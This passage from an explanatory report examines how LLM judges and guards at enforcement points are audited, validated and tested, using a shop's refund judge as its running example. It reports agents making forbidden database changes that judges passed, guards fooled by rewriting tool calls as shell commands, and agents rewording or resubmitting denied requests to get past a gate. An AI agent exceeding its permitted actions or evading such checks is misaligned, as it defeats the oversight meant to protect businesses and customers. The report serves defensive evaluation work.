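| Rules applied | Four limits, with the facts used: $60 paid, no earlier refund, original card | Whether the final verdict followed from the facts |
| Final verdict and its origin | Allow, from a new judge call | Whether a cache or an employee supplied the answer instead |
| Action taken | $60 paid, with the payment system's reference number | Whether the enforcement point carried out the verdict |

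The parsed verdict can differ from the judge's raw output. For example, a badly written parser might find the word "defect" in "not a defect" and record a "yes". An auditor can find that error only if the shop kept the raw output.

The enforcement point should write every row except the last before it contacts the payment system, then add the result. If it paid first and then crashed, the shop would have a refund without a record. If it can't write the record, it should fail closed, as it would if the judge were unavailable.

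### Protecting the log and the customer

An employee who approved a friend's refund might later want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, record n)

If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of these hashes, so the shop should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. Nobody can then rewrite earlier records without causing a mismatch with the outside party's copy.

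The chain doesn't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, and it can't reveal refunds that bypassed the log. To find those refunds, the shop has to compare the log with the payment system's list of refunds.

Keeping the judge's full input creates a privacy risk. A complaint may contain an address or describe a burn from hot water, and the surrounding conversation may contain more personal details. The shop could keep this text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. It should add a random value to the text before hashing and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short complaint and confirm the guess against the hash.

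After the deletion, the shop can still use the log to prove when the judge decided and what the verdict was, but nobody can check whether the verdict suited the complaint. The shop must therefore choose a retention period that covers most disputes without keeping customers' words indefinitely.

### Replaying the rules and rerunning the judge

An auditor can always replay the part of the decision that code made by feeding the judge's recorded answer and the other recorded facts into the same version of the rules. The rules must return the recorded verdict. If they return a different one, either the record or the software is wrong.

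Recomputing the judge's answer is much harder. An organization that runs its own open-weight judge with batch-invariant software can recompute the answer if it keeps the weights, the serving software and the same type of GPU. With a hosted model, the auditor can only run the query again. If the judge allows a refund for the slow kettle in 53% of runs, a single rerun will contradict an accurate record of an approval 47% of the time. Twenty reruns would at least show that the case was borderline.

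When a provider retires a model, its customers can no longer run cases through it. Before the retirement date, the shop can run its test cases and any disputed complaints through the old judge many times and store the answers, but it can't do this for disputes that arise later.

A provider can also change the software around a pinned model without its customers noticing. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, discusses this problem in medicine factories, which must show that the system they use today is still the one they tested. He argues that a manufacturer can't control changes it can't observe, so it needs a contract that requires its supplier to disclose them.

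### Whether the judge's explanation is the reason

Many judges return a short rationale with each verdict, but an auditor can't assume that it explains the verdict. If the judge gives its verdict first, the rationale can't have caused it, because the model wrote the rationale afterward. If the judge reasons first, the rationale does influence the verdict, but so may parts of the input that it never mentions.

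*The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and asked judges which answer was better. Swapping the labels changed some verdicts. Judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as coming from a language model or an unknown source. The judges' justifications never mentioned the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also measures the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped and the share of justifications that mention the label. If many verdicts change but few justifications mention the label, an auditor who reads only the justifications will miss what changed the verdicts. In the shop, a note that the customer is a "VIP" could have a similar hidden effect.

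A judge's explanations can shift as well as its verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare the same summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels and an impressive but meaningless badge. They also measured how much the explanation changed when a false label left the verdict unchanged. They found that labels and badges substantially affected the judges' output.

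These experiments used text comparisons, not policy checks, so they don't measure how often a refund judge's rationale leaves something out, but they do show that an auditor can't assume a rationale is complete. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model writing a plausible reason for a choice and identifying the source of the decision.

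Tapwal and colleagues address this by making the judge collect evidence before it can express a preference. The judge writes notes on each criterion and cites passages from the source. The software then locks the notes, and the judge must score and rank the summaries from them alone. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to labels. For a refund, the judge could first copy the words that describe a fault, and code could confirm that they appear in the complaint. A second call, which sees only those words and the definition of a defect, would then give the verdict. A "VIP" note could still influence which words the judge copies, but it could not directly affect the second call.

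To find out whether part of the input caused a verdict, the auditor can remove it and run the judge again. Suppose the judge allows a refund in 46 of 50 runs with the "VIP" note and in 31 of 50 without it. The note affects the verdict, even if the judge's rationales don't mention it. The auditor can run this test only if the judge still exists and a copy of the input was stored.

A customer may need less than that. If the shop can show her the clause that excludes dislike of a colour and the sentence in which she complains about the colour, she can judge for herself whether the refusal was justified, even if nobody knows what happened inside the model. The rationale can also expose a mistake, for example if it mentions a leaking lid when the complaint describes a leaking base.

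### Trying the judge before it can block a refund

Before letting a judge decide real cases, a team can run it without enforcing its verdicts. Databricks calls this Log mode, and Google Cloud has a similar dry-run mode. Databricks advises customers to check for both false positives and false negatives before they switch to enforcement. Customers must also turn on a table that stores the verdicts, or they will have none to inspect.

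During the trial, the shop's employees could keep deciding refunds while the system logs the judge's verdicts. The employees shouldn't see those verdicts before they decide, since they might just agree with them. The shop won't learn how the agent would respond to a denial from the judge, however, because the agent never receives one. It might give up, ask the customer for details or rewrite the request until it passed.

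The trial also supplies complaints for a fixed test set. *Annex 22*, a draft guideline on AI in medicine manufacturing, gives some of the most detailed advice on building one. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, published it for consultation in July 2025. Under the draft, manufacturers should include rare as well as common cases, verify the correct answers carefully, perhaps with several experts, and approve the pass mark before the test begins. Developers must not use the test cases to build the model. The shop therefore shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the test complaints and then report its score on those same complaints.

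Two employees could label each complaint independently. Complaints they agree on are clear cases with a right answer. The rest are borderline, so they are useful for testing the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured how often their employees are wrong. The shop could estimate this by giving a sample of old complaints to a second employee.

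*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) shows how a company can run such tests automatically whenever its software changes. The system checks recorded agent runs for forbidden tool calls, answers that the tools' results don't support, and steps in the wrong order. It stops a release if fewer than 95% of the verdicts are correct or if it misses a single critical violation. It classified all 55 test cases correctly, but Gupta wrote the cases to exercise these checks, and none involved a language model judge.

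Two of Gupta's points also apply to judges. Old recordings test only the checker, so a team that changes its agent has to record new runs. A team should also never let software replace the expected answers with the latest version's output, because every regression would then look like an approved change.

### Setting a pass mark for a judge that varies

Ordinary software passes its tests only if every case passes. Suppose a shop applies that rule to 200 clear complaints, and its judge has a 0.5% chance of getting each one wrong on any run. The judge will get all 200 right in only 37% of test runs. If the team repeats a failed test up to twice, the judge will pass 75% of the time, even though it has not changed.

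The shop should instead fix the number of runs in advance and set a limit on the error rate. Suppose it can tolerate refunds on 5% of the complaints that don't describe a defect. It tests the judge once on 300 such complaints and accepts the judge only if it wrongly allows eight or fewer refunds. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would pass only 3.4% of the time, and a worse judge even less often.

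This pass mark also rejects some acceptable judges. A judge that wrongly allows 4% of these complaints is within the limit but would pass only 15% of the time, while one that wrongly allows 2% would pass 85% of the time. To distinguish 4% from 5% reliably, the shop would need thousands of labelled complaints. The shop also needs a separate pass mark for false denials, because a judge that refuses everyone would pass this test.

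For critical errors, a company may insist on none at all, but a small test without errors proves little. If a judge makes no errors on n independent cases, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Gupta's test set has 12 critical cases. If those were a random sample of real cases, a judge that caught all 12 could still miss 22% of critical cases in practice. A company would need 299 cases without a miss to bring that limit below 1%. Running the same 12 cases 25 times each produces 300 verdicts, but they measure only how the judge behaves on those 12 cases.

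Repeated runs are the right way to test borderline complaints. If the judge refuses a particular refund 10% of the time, three runs have a 73% chance of showing no refusal, and 20 runs have a 12% chance. The shop could require at least 19 of 20 verdicts to match. When a complaint fails that test, the shop could send similar ones to an employee or clarify the policy, as it did with the six-minute limit on boiling time.

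### Testing again after a change

The shop should repeat these tests after any change to the model, the policy, the judge's prompt or the software that reads its answers. It should run the old and new versions on the same complaints and have an employee read every clear case where the verdict changed, because improvements and new mistakes can cancel out in the average. Running the same set every week can also detect changes that a provider hasn't announced.

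Even good tests miss cases that nobody thought to include. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A medicine manufacturer used a model to rate the seriousness of production problems, and its quality team approved each rating. The team did not notice that one site's problems were always rated low or medium until it compared several months of results by site. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging.

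The shop could make the same comparison by product and by language. If the judge refuses every complaint about toasters, each refusal may still look reasonable to the employee who reads it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires decisions to be traceable but doesn't require them to be repeatable. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention tamper-evident storage or rerunning a decision.

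Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a matching duty for providers. The Act's closest requirement to repeatability, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A judge with a steady error rate could plausibly meet that requirement even if some of its verdicts changed between runs.

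None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A kettle refund is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop would keep its records mainly to protect itself.

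Technical standards for these logs are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that neither this draft nor its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, was final.

The draft guideline for medicine factories covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use other models where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and language models are explicitly excluded from such uses. This may change. The European Medicines Agency found some support for generative AI in the consultation and held a workshop on the question in June and July 2026. The guideline was still a draft in early November.

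Drapeau thinks the main difficulty is that a manufacturer can't inspect a language model's training data, rely on its stated reasons or prevent its supplier from changing it. He thinks identical outputs matter less, since manufacturers already use biological tests and human inspectors whose results vary, and they measure that variation and keep it within limits. Batch-invariant software would let a language model meet the draft's definition of a deterministic model, but it wouldn't solve any of the three problems Drapeau raises.

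## What repeatable verdicts do and do not do for safety

A judge with a flip rate of zero gives the same verdict when it is run again, whether or not that verdict is right. In 2026, several groups measured both the repeatability and the accuracy of the same judges. Some of the most repeatable judges were also among the most accurate, but others missed most of what they were supposed to catch.

### A consistent judge that passed forbidden actions

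The judge in Im's experiment repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of cases. Two agents, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench three times under each of four set-ups, which produced 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scored each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. The judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript twice and returned "pass" or "fail" each time, without access to the correct answer or, in the basic version, the company's policy.

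In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the benchmark. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every conversation would have been perfectly consistent and would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, almost as often as this judge did.

Benchmarks can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling an ineligible booking. The judge passed all 11. It still passed 10 when Im gave it complete transcripts instead of shortened ones, and all 11 when Im also gave it the policy.

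Im then ran two stronger models on the same 120 conversations. The table shows the results with complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
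| Simple rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A refund judge with the same error pattern would protect the shop's money, but it would also deny refunds to most customers with leaking kettles.

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most forbidden changes but was also the least repeatable of the three models. Its two calls disagreed on 11 of 240 verdicts, compared with four for each of the others. However, 11 forbidden changes are too few to establish a link between catching them and being less repeatable.

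These judges had a broader task than a judge at an enforcement point. They assessed a whole conversation after it ended, and a polite ending may have hidden one bad action. A judge that decides only whether one cancellation complies with one clause may do better.

### A simple check that knew part of the answer

The rule-based check in the table makes no model call. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task didn't call for a change, or left it unchanged when the task did.

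The check was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im included a conversation in that group only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the check fails every such conversation. Its perfect score mainly shows how much the judges overlooked.

The 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent made the wrong decision about changing data are a harder test. The check caught 24 of them, including 13 in which the agent failed to make a necessary change. In most of the rest, the agent made a required change but got the details or the timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53.

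The check takes its first fact from the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that a company could instead specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. This would work for questions about opening hours, which should never lead to a refund. It would not work for the kettles, because complaints about a leak and about the colour are both refund requests, and the company would already need the verdict to know which of them should lead to a payment.

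### Gates that missed the evidence

Im also tested whether gates could prevent forbidden changes. Without gates, the agents made such changes in 60 of 540 conversations, all but two of them in airline tasks. The gates used GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero to compare each proposed change with the policy. In the first set-up, the gate only recorded which changes it judged forbidden. In the second, the agent could revise its proposal twice, but the last version went ahead regardless of the gate's verdict. Only the third could block a change, and doing so ended the conversation.

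Even the third produced no statistically significant reduction. The most promising result was for the GPT-4.1-mini agent on airline tasks. The forbidden change occurred only without the gates in 11 pairs of matching runs, and only with them in four. The gates may have made the GPT-4.1 agent worse on retail tasks. Right decisions about changing data became wrong in 17 pairs and wrong ones became right in four, although this difference could also be due to chance.

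Im traced two of the retail failures to missing evidence. The gate's model received a digest of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a database result, so the digest left it out. The gate rejected a legitimate change five times, the last four on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status. A perfectly repeatable model could easily have made the same mistake.

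Reddy and colleagues' hand-written checks, which raised success on the airline tasks, read the database directly. The two experiments used different agents and measured different outcomes, so they don't show how much of the contrast comes from using code instead of a model. Code that received only Im's digest would not have found the order's status either.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

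Two evaluators that both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither can tell a good action from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its overall pass rate but gave its verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

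Im's counts make a good example. The judge passed 95.6% of the conversations and the benchmark passed 53.4%, so the agreement expected by chance is:

p_e = 0.956 × 0.534 + 0.044 × 0.466 ≈ 0.531

The observed agreement was 0.562, so kappa is 0.031 / 0.469, or about 0.07. Agreement of 56.2% already looked poor, and a kappa this low means that the judge's verdicts matched the benchmark's only slightly more often than chance would predict.

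Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, which can make it misleading. Im's two annotators at first agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations. After they clarified the criterion and labelled the conversations again, they agreed on 74%, yet kappa fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often. Most enforcement points permit the great majority of calls, so a team should report false allows and false denials separately, alongside kappa.

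### Twenty-one judges tested for consistency and bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine companies. Each model judged which of two answers to a question was better. The researchers measured consistency by repeating the comparisons at temperature zero and calculating the chance-corrected agreement between runs. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should prefer the first answer half the time. They defined position bias as how far a judge's rate of preferring the first answer was from one half.

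Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest consistency in the study, 0.992, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and on 37% in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, its kappa against the correct labels was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem, with a consistency of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

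Consistency doesn't appear to be a bad sign. The three most consistent judges on JudgeBench were about equally consistent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the most accurate, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.84. The other was Qwen 3 8B, which was the third least accurate judge on the benchmark.

The researchers also report that judges matched people's choices on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, with kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement with three equally likely answers would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them, so disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the gap.

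Only some of these findings apply to a judge that allows or denies a single action. Position bias requires two answers to choose between, so its nearest counterpart here is a tendency towards one verdict, such as the one Im's judge showed. The study also found that judges barely favour longer answers, but this is weak evidence about whether a long complaint is more likely to win a refund.

The differences in rankings between benchmarks are more relevant. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, so a shop can't rely on a public ranking to choose a model to judge refunds.

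### A protocol for validating a judge

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before deploying a judge. They wrote the steps for pairwise comparisons, and the right-hand column adapts each one to refunds.

| Recommended step | Equivalent for a refund judge |
|---|---|
| Report kappa as well as plain agreement | Also report false allows and false denials separately |
| Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias | Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the fields, and count the changed verdicts |
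| Run each case at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off | Do the same, because a verdict cache makes any judge look perfectly consistent |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers | Use at least two sets of labelled complaints, for example about different products |
| If consistency exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | If verdicts almost never change, check the error rates before relying on them |

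The protocol doesn't test whether a judge responds to changes that should matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured this separately. Judges that scored at least 0.90 for ignoring irrelevant edits averaged 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 for responding to small edits that changed what they were supposed to assess. The shop could test for this by editing a complaint about a kettle that leaks from the base so that the kettle leaks only when overfilled, then checking that the verdict changes.

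The software around a judge can also create false consistency. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the program recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer, and its logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. An enforcement point that fails closed could have the same problem, because if the judge's output were always unreadable, it would deny every request and its decisions would be perfectly repeatable.

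### Steady and unsteady guards on the same attacks

Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the accuracy of 19 guards as well as how often the guards changed their verdicts on tool calls. The table shows six of the guards. The first column of figures is the flip rate after a change in whitespace.

| Guard | Flip rate | Unsafe steps blocked | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 97.7% | 1.2% |
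| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.4% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2% | 54.0% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 98.8% | 7.2% |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 89.2% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 97.6% | 17.9% |

Nemotron Nano 9B and gpt-oss-120b blocked almost the same share of safe steps. gpt-oss-120b changed its verdicts about ten times as often, but it let through only 2.4% of the unsafe steps, while Nemotron let through 46%. Gemma 4 E2B was steadier than either because it allowed nearly everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash was both steady and accurate, so a company with access to a guard like it doesn't have to choose between the two.

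A low flip rate on nearly identical inputs doesn't guarantee stable verdicts under larger changes of form. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote structured tool calls as shell commands with the same effect. A guard called Safiron changed 0.1% of its verdicts when a space was added, but 44% when the calls were rewritten. It caught only 31% of the unsafe steps in the original calls. Safiron was designed to judge plans, so this test may understate its accuracy, but the 0.1% and 44% figures compare the guard's own verdicts with one another.

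Three of the other four specialised guards also became much stricter with shell commands. Across the four affected guards, the share of safe steps blocked rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. The fifth guard, StepGuard, was almost unaffected.

### What agreement shows about a single case

Comparisons between judges don't show whether a steady verdict on a particular case deserves more trust than an unsteady one. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) studied this question in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered finance questions, many from professional exams, and then answered versions that the researchers had reworded, translated or otherwise altered.

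A model's original answer was wrong 34% of the time when its answers varied a lot between versions, and 6% of the time when they were consistent. Variation is therefore a useful warning, but consistent answers were so much more common that they still accounted for 60% of all errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. A shop that referred only inconsistent verdicts to an employee would catch many mistakes but might miss most of them.

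This experiment tested answers to questions, and some of the alterations were larger than any a rerun would involve, so the percentages may differ for refunds. Tests of models as graders support the same conclusion. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 models scored essays. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, so lowering it to zero made the scores steadier, but doing so hardly affected how harsh or lenient each model was on average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet Llama's scores matched human ratings less closely.

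*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in medicine, models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in benchmark performance. This illustrates how a model can reliably apply a wrong idea, although the correlation doesn't show that consistency caused the mistakes. The consistency studied here is also broader than giving the same verdict twice.

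### What repeatability does contribute

Engineers can fix a failure more easily if they can reproduce it. If a gate rejects a legitimate order change every time, an engineer can lengthen the digest and rerun the case once to see whether that fixed the problem. If the gate rejects it only 10% of the time, the engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and another 29 without a failure to be similarly confident that the repair worked.

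The problem with shell commands also has a repeatable solution. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about 40 lines that turns their shell commands back into structured calls before the guard sees them. The guard then receives its original input and, if it is repeatable, returns its original verdict. The parser would not work for arbitrary programs that an agent writes.

Repeatability also makes treatment more equal. If two customers choose the same ready-made complaint about the same kettle, it's hard to justify paying one and refusing the other. But this equal treatment extends only to customers whose words are identical, and the judge can still wrongly refuse them both.

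The strongest argument for a rule in code is that it is guaranteed to block the forbidden change whenever its conditions apply, including on the first attempt. Without such gates, the agent tested by Reddy and colleagues succeeded in all five attempts on only 8% of airline tasks, and because its failures were mostly silent, a company would not know which conversations to repeat. The researchers limit the guarantee to the blocked action, because the agent may still fail to help the customer. If the policy was translated into code wrongly, the code will enforce the mistake just as reliably.

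An engineer can state which amounts a $75 limit will block without trying them all, but even a perfectly repeatable judge doesn't offer that guarantee. If a judge passes a test on 300 complaints, the shop knows how it will rule on those 300, but has only a statistical estimate of how it will rule when the next customer describes a fault in a new way.

### Two kinds of error over 1,000 forbidden actions

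An invented example shows when a variable judge is safer than a repeatable one. Three judges each check the same 1,000 forbidden refunds:

- The first always allows the same 50 and always denies the rest.
- The second always denies 900 and has a 20% chance of allowing each of the other 100 whenever it sees them.
- The third has a 5% chance of allowing any of the 1,000.

| Judge | Flip rate | Allowed on the first attempt | Allowed within five attempts | Allowed within five attempts if a cache keeps the first verdict |
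|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Variable on 100 cases | 3.2% | 20 | 67 | 20 |
| Variable on every case | 9.5% | 50 | 226 | 50 |

The figures for the variable judges are averages. If each request arrives once, the second judge is the safest, although 3.2% of its verdicts change between runs. If the agent can keep resubmitting a refused request, the second judge loses its advantage on the fourth attempt, when the average number of allowed refunds reaches 59. Caching the first verdict restores the advantage unless the agent can avoid the cache by changing the request. The first and third judges make the same number of mistakes on the first attempt, but the third is much more dangerous because any forbidden refund might get through after enough attempts.

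The second judge's mistakes are also easier to spot in advance. If the shop calls it three times for each request, its verdicts will differ on about 48 of the 100 doubtful refunds, and an employee can review those. The first judge will give the same wrong verdict all three times on each of its 50 mistakes.

The first judge's mistakes may be easier to correct, though, once somebody finds them. Suppose 1,000 forbidden requests arrive each month, once each, and after a month an employee notices what the 50 wrong refunds have in common and adds a rule that blocks them. The first judge's total stays at 50 wrong refunds, while the second judge's reaches 60 by the end of the third month. If nobody notices the pattern, the first judge keeps allowing 50 a month, and anyone who discovers a complaint that gets a wrong refund can use it again.

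The comparison leaves out honest customers, so the shop would have to run all three judges on permitted refunds too before choosing one.
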